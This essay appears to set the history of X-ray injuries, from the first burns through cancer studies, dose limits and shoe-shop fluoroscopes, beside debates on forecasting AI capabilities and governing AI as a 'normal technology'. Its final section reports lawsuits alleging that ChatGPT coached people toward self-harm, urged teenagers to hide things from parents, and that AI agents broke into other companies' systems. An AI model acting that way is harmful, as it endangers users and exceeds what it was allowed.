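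Later work suggests that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, rather than by size. On two large sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point. This was true for accuracy and for two measures that give gradual credit, including the probability the model assigned to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several gradual measures changed abruptly at the same time as small models were trained.

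Chance also affects which abilities a model acquires. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the random numbers that set their starting weights. Larger models are more likely to succeed. The researchers studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each, and found that an ability appeared suddenly when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to use for the task. A forecaster who knows only a model's size can therefore give the odds that it will acquire such an ability, but cannot predict whether it will.

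### Forecasting a particular capability

Researchers have developed several ways to predict whether larger models will have an ability when small models score zero on it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two from 2024. In one, called PassUntil, researchers let a small model try a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, which gives them a low but usable success rate to extend to larger models. In the other, they give small models extra training on the task so that the ability appears at a smaller size, and use the shift to estimate when it will appear without the extra training.

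The most precise recent forecasts concern timing. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an experiment on 30 small language models trained with identical settings. It tracked induction, the ability to continue a pattern by copying what followed the same word earlier in the text. The models acquired induction at different times, but they first developed a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. They developed this component in almost exactly the same order as they later acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The component typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15 per cent of the training run.

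The researchers then froze their forecasting rule, registered what would count as success, and tested the rule on two new kinds of training. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of one kind and nine out of ten of the other, with no false alarms. To try to break the rule, they invented a language in which looking back at the previous word was useful in itself, and blocked the models from acquiring induction. The simple rule then raised a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter rule that combined several signs of the mechanism raised none.

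This forecasting is impressive, but it works for an ability that researchers have already named and whose precursor they have already found, in models far smaller than the ones people use. Exploit writing draws on many skills, and a forecaster would first have to work out which internal changes to watch. For large models, security forecasts are still mostly trends like AISI's, and two models broke AISI's trend within months.

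### People forecast the misuse of AI

Forecasters have done much better at saying what AI might be used for. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017 and considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years. They listed the automatic discovery of software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them, and noted that a system that examines software for flaws can serve both attack and defence. One of the report's 26 authors, Dario Amodei, later became chief executive of Anthropic.

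One of their invented scenarios describes how this might happen. Developers use neural networks to improve fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Large companies use the new tools to protect themselves. A year or two later criminals adopt them, infect hundreds of millions of devices and demand €300 from each of tens of millions of people.

The scenario is close to the worry Anthropic raised about Mythos Preview eight years later, but it involves a specialised hacking tool rather than a general-purpose model that an engineer can ask for an exploit in ordinary English. Brundage and colleagues also said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. They expected that hacking tools might eventually outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time".

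Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, shows how hard the timing is even for an expert. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the dangers of its new model GPT-2, and Carlini, then at Google, attended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He was right about GPT-2, which by his account did no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was merely incompetent and the people who worried about its successors had a point. Carlini wrote this in March 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. His main security concern was cheap phishing, with fraudulent messages tailored to each victim. He also mentioned models that could find unknown flaws in the Linux operating system, but set them aside because the danger was too obvious to need arguing. About a year later he was the first-named author of Anthropic's report on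 a model that could find such flaws.

X-ray burns have no comparable history of warnings. In Womack's account, people who worked with the rays noticed the burns on their own bodies. Nobody could have warned of the burns before November 1895, because nobody knew the rays existed.

People in the 1890s had less relevant experience to draw on, and were not simply more careless. Brundage and colleagues could start from crimes that people already committed and ask what would change if a machine did the work. Human hackers had been writing exploits for decades, so the danger had a name and experts who understood it before any model could write one. Doctors in 1896 had seen burns from heat, but had no experience of an invisible beam that injured skin without being felt at the time.

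### Kind, level and date

Much of the argument about whether these discoveries were accidents comes from treating "unforeseen" as one thing. People can fail to foresee three things about a capability:

- **Its kind:** what sort of thing the system can do, such as photograph bones or write exploits.
- **Its level:** how well it can do it, how reliably, and against what defences.
- **Its date:** when it will be able to.

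Physicists did not foresee the kind of discovery that X-rays were, so they could not ask about its level or date. Womack is right that some discovery was coming, but knowing that would not have let anyone prepare for this one. People had named the kind of capability seen in Mythos Preview by 2018, but its level was higher than most existing tests could measure, and Epoch AI estimates that it came about seven months early. The people who worried about GPT-2 were roughly right about the kind of hazard but expected it several years too soon.

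A mistake about which capabilities will appear is harder to guard against than a mistake about when they will appear. Because Anthropic knew that a model might write exploits, it could test for the ability while its models were still failing almost every time. AISI can respond to its broken trend by writing longer tasks and testing more often. But Brundage and colleagues also expected criminals to invent uses of AI that were not on the researchers' list, and nobody can design a test for a capability, or predict when it will appear, before someone has thought of it.

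## How X-ray injuries were noticed, disputed and reduced

After Röntgen announced the rays, people discovered the first hazard without needing a list of possible ones, because burns appeared on their skin. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) describes what doctors learned over the next hundred years. After the first burns, doctors took about four years to agree on the cause, and almost fifty to find good evidence that radiologists were dying of leukaemia, a cancer of the blood.

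### Injuries that nobody felt at the time

Within three months of the announcement, one experimenter had lost a patch of hair from trying to detect a coin through his head. A month later Thomas Edison complained that long experiments had left his eyes sore and red. By the end of 1896 many workers had burnt hands, and a few were ill. One man exposed his abdomen to the rays for two hours a day and developed pain and diarrhoea. He recovered during a fortnight in the country, fell ill again when he went back to his experiments, and recovered again once he shielded his body with lead.

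That comes close to a controlled experiment on one person, and it suggested that the tube was the cause. But a working tube also produced electrical discharges, and lead would have shielded him from those too.

The injuries were easy to miss because they came late. In August 1896 a Swedish newspaper described a 17-year-old in Berlin whom experimenters had X-rayed almost daily for four weeks, usually for five to ten minutes at a time. The side of his face nearest the tube turned red-brown and peeled. Some of his hair fell out, and a plate-sized area of his back lost its outer skin. According to the report, which Lindell (2019) reprints in *Pandora's Box*, neither he nor the experimenters had noticed anything wrong during the sessions.

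Modern measurements help to explain why some people suffered badly and others not at all. Gerrit Kemerink tested a surviving X-ray system from 1896 (Medical Xpress, 2011). A picture of a hand took 90 minutes and gave the skin a dose of 74 milligrays (0.074 Gy), nearly 1,500 times the dose from a modern machine. (A gray, or Gy, is one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue.) Skin begins to redden after a single exposure of about 2 Gy (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015, *Early X-ray workers*), so it would have taken about 27 such pictures in quick succession to redden a hand (2 ÷ 0.074 ≈ 27). A patient who sat for one picture would probably have seen no harm, while an operator who kept testing the tube on his own hand could easily have passed the threshold.

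In February 1897 Andrew Wilson wrote in the Illustrated London News that hair loss and inflamed skin from X-rays showed how powerful the rays were, and hoped that somebody would find a use for these "at present undesirable effects". A medical journal reprinted his remarks as *Peculiarities of the X-Rays*. Doctors did later find a use for the rays' ability to damage tissue, in treating tumours.

### The dispute over the cause

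In 1896 a writer named Bowles was the first to suggest in print that the rays themselves did the damage. Many specialists disagreed. Sylvanus Thompson, the first president of the Röntgen Society in Britain, thought electric charges might be responsible. Others suspected ultraviolet light, ozone forming in the tissues, platinum particles from the tube or the platinum compounds on fluorescent screens. These suspicions were sensible, because the tubes ran on high voltages and people knew that electricity could burn, whereas the rays produced no heat that anyone could feel.

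In *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, a letter to a journal in May 1898, William Rollins of Boston declared it well established that the rays could not burn. He cited the inventor Nikola Tesla, who had said that nobody would be burnt if a grounded aluminium screen, which carries electric charge away, stood between the tube and the patient. Rollins had also produced severe burns himself with a tube that gave off no X-rays. He considered the matter "proved from both sides" and wanted patients to sue anyone who burned them.

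Neither argument proves what Rollins thought. Burns from a tube that produced no X-rays show that electricity can injure skin, but X-rays might injure it too. An aluminium screen also stops the weakest X-rays, which the skin absorbs most readily, so it may have protected patients for a reason he had not considered.

To test whether the rays or the electricity caused the injuries, someone needed to block the electricity and let the rays through. In 1900 Robert Kienböck of Vienna published experiments on rats that persuaded specialists the rays were to blame. Rollins, who less than three years earlier had insisted that X-rays could not burn, confirmed the finding in 1901. He exposed guinea pigs to X-rays inside a grounded metal cage, which kept electric charge away from them, and they still died.

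The delay mattered because people who misidentified the cause of the injuries chose the wrong protection. Someone who blamed electricity might change the power supply or put up a thin metal sheet, and keep working close to the tube.

### A doctor's protest against fear

In February 1898, G. H. Stover, a doctor at the University of Denver, gave a talk to a local medical society titled *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* (inflammation of the skin). He complained that newspaper stories about X-ray burns were frightening patients and hampering surgeons. One Denver operator had begun asking patients to sign away their right to damages. Stover thought this absurd, and argued that a doctor might almost as reasonably ask the same of patients before prescribing calomel, a mercury compound that had made some patients lose their teeth.

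Stover blamed the burns on unsuitable equipment, exposures that were too long and tubes placed too close to the body. He was right about time and distance. But he thought the main cause was the kind of current, and that operators should power their tubes with a static machine rather than an induction coil. A colleague had told him that static machines had also caused six or eight burns. Stover replied that those operators had used the wrong sort of discharge. He could have explained away other burns in the same way, so it is hard to see what evidence would have changed his mind.

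He also cited his own exposure, saying he was "bathed in the X-rays" every day. About thirty times he had stood for fifteen minutes with his chest a couple of inches from the tube while other people looked at his heart, and he often put his face nearly as close so that they could see his skull. He said he had not noticed "the slightest ill effects".

There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but his good health in February 1898 was poor evidence, because nobody had knowingly been using X-rays for much more than two years. Among the fatal cases that Kemerink and colleagues studied, chronic dermatitis appeared on average eight and a half years after a worker began using them.

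### The Galway trial

Patients in Paris and Chicago went to court over X-ray injuries in April 1899, and Dr John Weldon later won $6,750 from the makers of a machine that had burned him. A case from Galway in Ireland, which Derham (2026) reconstructs from newspaper reports in *The great Galway x rays case 1904*, shows why others found it hard to win.

Thomas McCullagh was seven when part of a needle apparently lodged in his knee. His family took him to Queen's College, where William Haire, a mechanical assistant who had first come to Galway to teach weaving, ran the X-ray equipment. Haire and the family's doctor, Nicholas Colahan, X-rayed the knee seven times between December 1902 and April 1903. Haire said the early exposures lasted 25 to 30 minutes each, with the tube about nine inches from the skin. The boy developed a deep sore and spent six months in a Dublin hospital. His father sued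 Haire, Colahan and the college on his behalf.

The witnesses had very different ideas of normal practice. One of the boy's experts kept the tube 18 inches from a child and never exposed for more than about five minutes. Another thought a minute or so was enough, though he allowed that older equipment needed longer. A Dublin surgeon gave 30-minute exposures at six inches. Henry Lewis Jones, a hospital specialist from London, agreed that a skilled operator might give 25 minutes on each of two consecutive days, but conceded that this would be "risky".

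Some witnesses left out their own injuries. John Hall-Edwards, the editor of a radiology journal, swore that he had never produced a burn, perhaps taking the question to be about patients. He had burnt his own arms as early as 1896, and surgeons amputated his left hand in 1908. Richard Lane Joynt, who gave evidence for the boy, always wore bandages on his burnt hands, but neither side asked him about them.

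The judge told the jury that most of the experts thought the risk of a burn "infinitesimal" compared with the possible effects of a needle in the knee. After about an hour and a half, the jurors found that X-rays had caused the sore, but they found no negligence in the distance, the length or number of the exposures, or the type of machine, and the family lost. A reporter thought the costs could reach at least £2,500, more than forty times Haire's yearly salary.

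The two findings are consistent. The legal test was whether Haire and Colahan had used ordinary care and skill, and the profession had not yet settled what that meant. Because there was no agreed limit on exposure, the jury could compare Haire's 30 minutes only with the habits of individual practitioners, and his exposure fell within their range.

In an earlier American case, a patient developed an ulcer after five 30-minute X-ray exposures to find a lost gold tooth crown. A Minnesota court refused to hear his expert, who was a physicist rather than a doctor. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial on appeal, but the patient lost that too.

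### Counting the users and the dead

By the time of the Galway trial, doctors had begun to find cancer as well as burns. In 1902 Frieben reported a skin cancer in a technician who, according to *Historical view of the effects of radiation on cancer cells*, regularly tested X-rays on his own hand. More such cancers followed, usually on hands that already had chronic dermatitis, and Doll writes that many of the people affected died.

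Case reports cannot show how dangerous the work was, because they leave out everyone who came to no harm. Kemerink and colleagues began with the *Ehrenbuch*, a German book of honour with biographies of 404 radiation victims from many countries, and added eight people from the Netherlands. They knew the professions of 392 of the dead, including 253 doctors, 57 technicians and 38 engineers. To work out the risk, they also needed the number of people who had used X-rays, which nobody had recorded.

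They estimated it with mark-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

The people in the *Ehrenbuch* who were working in a given country and year took the place of the marked fish. A list of members of the national X-ray society, or of visitors to its congress, served as the second catch. Suppose that B people in the book were working at the time, L people were on the list, and S people were in both. The total number of users is then about

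N = B × L ÷ S

If the book listed 50 people working in Germany, and ten of them appeared on a society's list of 200, the estimate would be 50 × 200 ÷ 10 = 1,000 users. Kemerink and colleagues used a slightly different formula that corrects for bias in small samples.

The method assumes that future victims made up the same share of the list as of all users. But the keenest users may have been more likely both to join a society and to receive large doses. The list would then contain too many future victims, so the estimated number of users would be too low and the estimated risk too high. Kemerink and colleagues acknowledge that the lists did not strictly meet this assumption, though they think the effect was limited.

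The estimated number of X-ray users in the United States rises from about 270 in 1900 to 610 in 1903. For Germany, society membership lists suggest about 770 users in 1906 and 1,170 in 1908, and congress lists suggest somewhat fewer. These figures cover people who used X-rays seriously in medicine or supplied the equipment. The lists leave out beauty parlours that used the rays to remove hair, and doctors who used them occasionally without joining a society.

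The risk to a beginner is the number of people who started in a year and later died of radiation injury, divided by everyone who started that year:

| Country and period | Future victims starting each year | All beginners each year | Risk of eventual death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1905–1908 | 2.8 | about 220 | 1.3% |
| United States, 1900–1903 | 2.5 | 118 | 2.1% |

Kemerink and colleagues estimated the number of beginners from the yearly growth in the number of users. If some people also gave up X-ray work each year, there were more beginners than they estimated, and the real risk was lower than they calculated.

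The figures for 1896 are much less certain because there were no membership lists. Kemerink and colleagues assumed that roughly the same number of people took up X-rays each year, and so took a higher number of future victims among those who started in a given year to mean a higher risk. On that assumption, 13 per cent of Germans and 24 per cent of Americans who started in 1896 eventually died from working with X-rays. The researchers call these figures somewhat speculative, and the curves used to estimate them are based on only 57 German and 41 American victims across all years. If the initial excitement drew in more people in 1896 than started in a typical later year, the true risk for that year was lower.

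For people who started after 1896, the risk fell sharply at first and then more slowly, until it was nearly zero for those who started in 1935. Kemerink and colleagues credit both better equipment and more careful behaviour. The only noticeable interruption came around the First World War, when poorly trained staff used large numbers of new machines in primitive conditions. The last part of the fall may be partly an effect of record-keeping, because a person who began in 1935 and died thirty years later could enter the book only if its editors were still collecting names in 1965. Most of the fall came too early to be affected by this.

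The danger also varied by occupation. On the German lists, people who supplied the equipment were 2.8 times as likely as doctors to become victims later.

### Decades between the dose and the death

Many victims lived for a long time after they first used X-rays. A writer named Hesse had tried to measure the delays in 1911, and the later figures are very different:

| Time from first use of X-rays | Average found by Kemerink and colleagues | Number of victims | Average found by Hesse in 1911 |
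|---|---|---|---|
| To chronic dermatitis | 8.5 years | 109 | 7.5 years |
| To skin cancer (or, in the later study, loss of a finger) | 19.5 years | 110 | 9 years |
| To death | 30.4 years | 198 | 9.5 years |

Hesse underestimated how long X-rays took to kill because in 1911 nobody had used them for more than about fifteen years, so he could count only the people who had died quickly. Anyone who studies a slow harm soon after it begins will also see only the early cases, and will think the harm acts faster than it does.

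Victims' outcomes also varied widely around the averages. Clausen, the first person in the book to die, died in 1900. Another, Dessauer, began experimenting at 15 and died at 81, after more than a hundred operations. Where Kemerink and colleagues could compare victims' lifespans with their life expectancy, the victims had lost an average of 9.5 years, but 43 of the 182 had lived longer than expected.

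Everybody in the sample died of the injury being measured, so the delays describe only how the disease progressed in people it killed. They do not show how many workers developed dermatitis and recovered, or how long a typical user stayed healthy. The averages also cover different groups of people, because some biographies give a date of death but no date for the first dermatitis. We therefore cannot subtract one average from another to find how long a particular person took to go from dermatitis to cancer. The difference in groups is probably also why the average loss of an arm comes slightly before the average loss of a hand.

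The delay meant that workers could feel well after a harmful dose. Several operators believed they were naturally insensitive to X-rays because years of work had done them no visible harm. Long after reducing their exposure, some developed dermatitis from doses they had received at the start of their careers.

### Lead, codes of practice and a dose limit

Once specialists agreed that X-rays caused the injuries, they knew broadly how to limit the harm, because lead absorbs the rays and the beam weakens with distance. They also began to measure the rays. Google Arts & Culture's *X-ray*, an exhibition by the German Röntgen Museum, shows a measuring instrument that Guido Holzknecht designed in 1902 and another that Kienböck made around 1905.

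The first people to adopt protection had often already received a dangerous dose. Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim, who ran an X-ray laboratory in San Francisco, tested lead, aluminium, iron and copper as shields, and in 1904 she urged operators to stand behind glass screens. Surabhi and Ganti (2025) report in *Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim* that surgeons amputated her right arm in 1905 and that she died that August.

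In 1903, Heinrich Albers-Schönberg of Hamburg found that X-rays damaged the testes of rabbits. Doll quotes a visitor who found him dressed "in a veritable suit of armour" by 1905. That year his friend Alban Köhler began working behind a lead-shielded wall, according to *Alban Köhler, the pioneer of osteoradiology*. Köhler still developed thickened skin on his fingers and toes, and Albers-Schönberg lost his left hand in 1910.

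The Philadelphia doctor Mihran Kassabian also died in 1910, at 42. His obituary, *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910), calls his life "a sacrifice on the altar of science". Doll objects to this sort of language because people who did not know what might happen to them were victims rather than martyrs. That is a fair description of the workers of 1896, but Kassabian graduated in 1898, when he could have read about burns in the newspapers, although nobody had yet reported a cancer.

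For years protection depended on what each operator knew and chose to do. Surabhi and Ganti date the first professional safety recommendations to 1913. Doll begins with Britain's Röntgen Society, which called for a code of practice in 1915 because the war had brought in many new operators, though he says few people seem to have paid attention.

The dentist Charles Eller had not heard the advice when he bought an X-ray machine in 1917, as he recounts in *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator* (Eller, 1920). He asked whether he needed a lead screen, and the sellers repeatedly assured him that the lead glass around the tube was enough. A year later his fingers blistered. He closed his office for eight weeks, but the blisters returned by the evening of the day he reopened. An eminent X-ray specialist in Baltimore, who had himself lost "a finger or two", assured him that this was not an X-ray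 burn. Eller sold the machine, writing that he would rather keep his hands.

His story suggests that a lack of knowledge was no longer the main obstacle. Specialists had understood the danger for more than fifteen years, but the people he asked for advice were trying to sell him something.

Formal rules came in the next two decades. The American Roentgen Ray Society set up a protection committee in 1920, and a group of British scientists published recommendations in 1921. An international congress in Stockholm adopted the British rules, with small changes, in 1928. Radiologists also agreed on a measure of dose that year, so a committee could set a numerical limit instead of just advising caution. In 1934 the recommended limit became one rad a week in Doll's units, or 0.01 Gy. That limit stayed in place until after the Second World War.

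### The harm that the limit missed

The 1934 limit was very cautious by the standard of visible injury. Kemerink and colleagues cite an estimate that a total of 69 Gy, spread over time, causes long-term skin damage in half of people. A worker who received the full 0.01 Gy allowed each week would take more than 130 years to reach that total.

According to Doll, specialists believed from 1928 until 1945 that they could use radiation without endangering operators or causing patients long-term harm. They thought that preventing visible tissue damage would prevent cancer. This was reasonable for skin cancer, which they had seen develop from chronic dermatitis, but wrong for leukaemia, which has no early signs on the hands.

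In 1927 Hermann Muller showed that X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies, roughly in proportion to the dose, which implied that no dose was entirely safe. Specialists accepted this for inherited damage and told workers to shield their reproductive organs. Most did not apply it to cancer, because they did not yet believe that mutations caused cancer. But in 1931 Martland, who investigated the deaths of factory workers who had painted watch dials with radium, suggested that if cancer began with a mutation, even minute amounts of radioactive material might cause it.

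Doctors had also reported leukaemia in radiation workers since 1911, but only a few cases at a time. A French doctor, Aubertin, said in 1931 that he had seen the disease in five radiologists and in only one other physician. The next year, a reviewer found only 14 acceptable cases in the medical literature. Nobody could tell whether 14 was a lot, because nobody knew how many radiologists there were or how often other doctors developed leukaemia.

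In his 1944 study, March matched the membership list of the American Roentgen Ray Society against death notices in medical journals. Of the radiologists whose cause of death he could find, 4.57 per cent had died of leukaemia, compared with 0.44 per cent of more than 50,000 other physicians.

March had causes of death for only 173 radiologists, so his figure represents about eight leukaemia deaths. At the rate for other physicians, he would have expected fewer than one (0.0044 × 173 ≈ 0.8). A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. But his figures are shares of deaths rather than risks, and they could mislead if radiologists died less often of other causes or if their doctors looked harder for leukaemia. Either explanation seems unlikely to produce a tenfold difference. March pointed out that some of the other physicians had also used X-rays, which would have made the gap look smaller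 than it was.

He still wrote only of what would follow "if" a relationship existed. Stronger evidence came from surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, which had found more leukaemia by 1952, and from a study Doll helped to run of 14,000 patients given radiotherapy for a disease of the spine. Even in 1960, some distinguished radiobiologists resisted the idea that radiation caused cancer through mutations.

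Experts, by contrast, overestimated the risk of inherited damage. For years the public worried most about this harm, though it turned out to be the smaller one. In 1956 Britain's Medical Research Council estimated that 0.3 to 0.8 Gy would double the human mutation rate. Forty years of research on the children of the bomb survivors found no statistically significant effect, and Doll then put the doubling dose for slow exposure at about 4 Gy or more.

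### X-rays in the shoe shop

While specialists were writing their codes, shops were X-raying children with the shoe-fitting machines that Strickland described, called fluoroscopes. Wisconsin 101, a state history project, traces them to Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor who built a machine to examine the feet of First World War veterans. Lowe applied for a patent in 1919, and a Milwaukee shoe dealer was apparently using a fluoroscope that same year. The patent was not granted until 1927, the year Strickland gives for the machines reaching the market.

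The shoe-fitting X-ray machine did little to improve the fit. It showed the foot only from above, and shoe trade articles seldom claimed that it helped. They recommended it to make a salesman's advice look scientific and to steer customers towards more expensive shoes. A Canadian trade journal wrote in 1947, "Kiddies love it!" Nearly 10,000 machines were in use in the United States.

By then the medical profession had known about X-ray burns for fifty years, and newspapers had covered the deaths of early workers, but nobody published measurements from the shops until the late 1940s. Shop assistants stood beside the machine all day. At the outputs the 1948 Detroit survey found, a ten-second look would have given a customer's feet between about 27 and 125 times the recommended daily limit.

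Milwaukee began to regulate shoe-fitting fluoroscopes in November 1950. Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them in 1957, and 34 states had done so by 1960. Most shops were already getting rid of the machines, because they had begun to alarm well-informed parents and no longer helped to sell shoes.

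## Whether the X-ray record should reassure or warn us about AI

By 1960 doctors were using X-rays routinely within recommended dose limits. That outcome supports a reassuring account of the period. People noticed the burns, agreed on the cause and learned to protect themselves, until people starting X-ray work had almost no risk of dying from it. Patients kept the medical benefits, and no government had to ban X-ray tubes.

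The same record also supports a warning. People noticed the burns first, but a worse harm, cancer, came later. Enthusiasts disputed the evidence. Stover blamed his patients' fear of burns partly on a "sensational New York daily" that had reported a young woman's hair loss, an injury that X-rays do cause.

Protection against X-rays spread slowly even after it was invented. William Rollins designed a wooden box lined with lead paint, with a single opening for the beam, and recommended that doctors wear lead aprons. But he did little to promote his designs, and AuntMinnie's *Moments in Radiology History* reports that for two decades most X-ray users neither heard of them nor took other precautions. According to Open Oregon's *Radiation History in the U.S.*, the US Food and Drug Administration advised against using X-ray shoe-fitting machines on children in 1953, but a Boston shop was still using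 one in the early 1970s.

The reassuring account and the warning are both accurate, because people who took up X-rays later benefited from what others had learned, and those who started in 1896 could not. Someone who takes up a new technology in its first years should therefore find little comfort in how safe it eventually becomes.

### AI as a normal technology

In writing about AI, the nearest counterpart to the reassuring account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue mainly from electricity rather than X-rays. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society gradually, through the decisions of people and institutions. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet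 as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Electric power made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

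Safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of practice against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not put unreliable cars on the roads to gather experience. Narayanan and Kapoor think most important uses of AI will be more like driving than chess, which would give people time to find problems while the stakes are still fairly low.

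About 40 per cent of US adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while 20 per cent adopted the personal computer within three years. This seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but they reply that buying a computer was a much bigger commitment than trying a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each.

They put most weight on resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, rather than assuming that people will foresee every risk. They want governments to build resilience before knowing exactly what will go wrong. Their proposals include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and a requirement to report harmful incidents. A reporting requirement would have helped with X-rays, because operators who disagreed about whether the rays or the electricity caused burns could still have reported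 the burns.

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. Their tone has become more urgent, however. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions", whereas the new essay says that adapting to it will take "dramatic institutional change".

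Kapoor and colleagues take a position between two groups. One expects superintelligent AI to remove every obstacle to its use, and the other wants to protect existing institutions from it. In medicine, for example, the first group predicts that AI will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but want to ask how to make them faster without making them less safe.

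The history of X-rays only partly fits the argument about slow adoption. Doctors agreed almost immediately that X-rays could find fractures and foreign bodies, but hospitals took several decades to make them part of routine care and had to reorganise how they worked first, much as factories did with electricity. The injuries, however, began within months, because an enthusiast with a tube could burn his hand whether or not hospitals had adopted the technology.

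Slow adoption may therefore delay a technology's benefits more reliably than its harms. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for deliberate misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), noting that an attacker can bypass organisations' slow adoption process. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home also bypasses that process.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

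People who see a warning in histories like that of X-rays worry most about the delay between a harm and the evidence for it. If the number of people using a product doubles every year and its harm takes five years to appear, then when the first users fall ill, 32 times as many people (2⁵) will be using it, and nearly all of them will still look healthy. Anyone who judges the product by its typical user will conclude that it is safe, as Stover did when he judged X-rays by his own health after two years.

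*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, applies the worry to AI. She suspects their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and she considers better governance extremely urgent. The journalist Derek Thompson takes a position between the two. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly. But he thinks AI's risks are hard to judge from past technologies because some of its abilities surprise even its developers, and he is open to "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from releasing products that are too dangerous.

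Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such action should need a strong justification, because it restricts people on the basis of harms that have not happened, and the burden often falls on companies whose tools somebody else might misuse. Governments may also bypass the normal democratic process to impose it. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Court rulings and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

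The X-ray record gives some grounds for both reassurance and warning. The New Jersey bill against X-ray opera glasses was a precaution, but it would have done nothing about burns or cancer. Legislators who act before they understand a hazard can easily regulate the wrong thing. But operators who used shorter exposures and stood behind lead to avoid burns also reduced their risk of leukaemia, which they knew nothing about. A precaution against a known harm can also protect against unknown ones if it reduces exposure to their common source.

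Much of the disagreement about AI is over how people will respond to danger. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report with 75 expert contributors, noted that researchers often disagree about risks because they expect society to take different steps to limit them. Someone who expects companies and regulators to act on the first signs of harm can reasonably wait for those signs, but the people who ran X-ray equipment mostly did not act on such signs for years.

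### How many people are exposed, and who can count the harm

Kemerink and colleagues estimate that only about 300 to 600 Americans used X-rays in medicine between 1900 and 1903, whereas more than a billion people use AI in 2026. The two figures count different things, so they do not show that over a million times as many people are now at risk.

The X-ray figure counts operators but not their patients. Most AI users are more like the patients, because they receive what the system produces but don't build or run it. A fairer comparison would be between AI users and everyone who had ever had an X-ray, including children whose feet were X-rayed in shoe shops. Even that comparison would not account for differences in exposure. An operator might receive hundreds of times the dose of a patient, and one person may confide in a chatbot for hours while another asks it for a recipe.

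The number of AI users still matters for rare harms. Suppose that a harm affects 10 in every 100,000 people each year, and that using a chatbot raises the number to 11. An increase that small would cause one extra case in about 170 years among 600 X-ray operators, but 10,000 extra cases every year among a billion chatbot users.

Those 10,000 cases could be hard to detect, because another 100,000 users would have suffered the same harm anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 16 million chatbot users and as many similar non-users for a year. March needed only a handful of leukaemia deaths among radiologists to detect a difference, because it was so large.

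Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that some harms are hard to trace. When a vehicle fails, people can usually tell what went wrong, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If so, the reassuring account fits the first group much better, because people can learn only from injuries they can connect to a cause.

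The answer also depends on who holds the evidence. According to Doll, epidemiologists in 1895 studied little except infectious disease, so experts lacked both the methods and the records. *Radiation Evangelists* adds that medical users often seemed to know less as they gained experience with X-rays, because they had no theory of what radiation did to living tissue.

Researchers now have the methods, and AI companies have records of what their chatbots wrote, but outsiders can see only a small part of them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports, so it contains the cases that journalists found interesting. Doctors in the 1890s learned about many X-ray injuries in much the same way.

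### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. The states say that these harms, and those from AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people about how well it had tested ChatGPT for safety.

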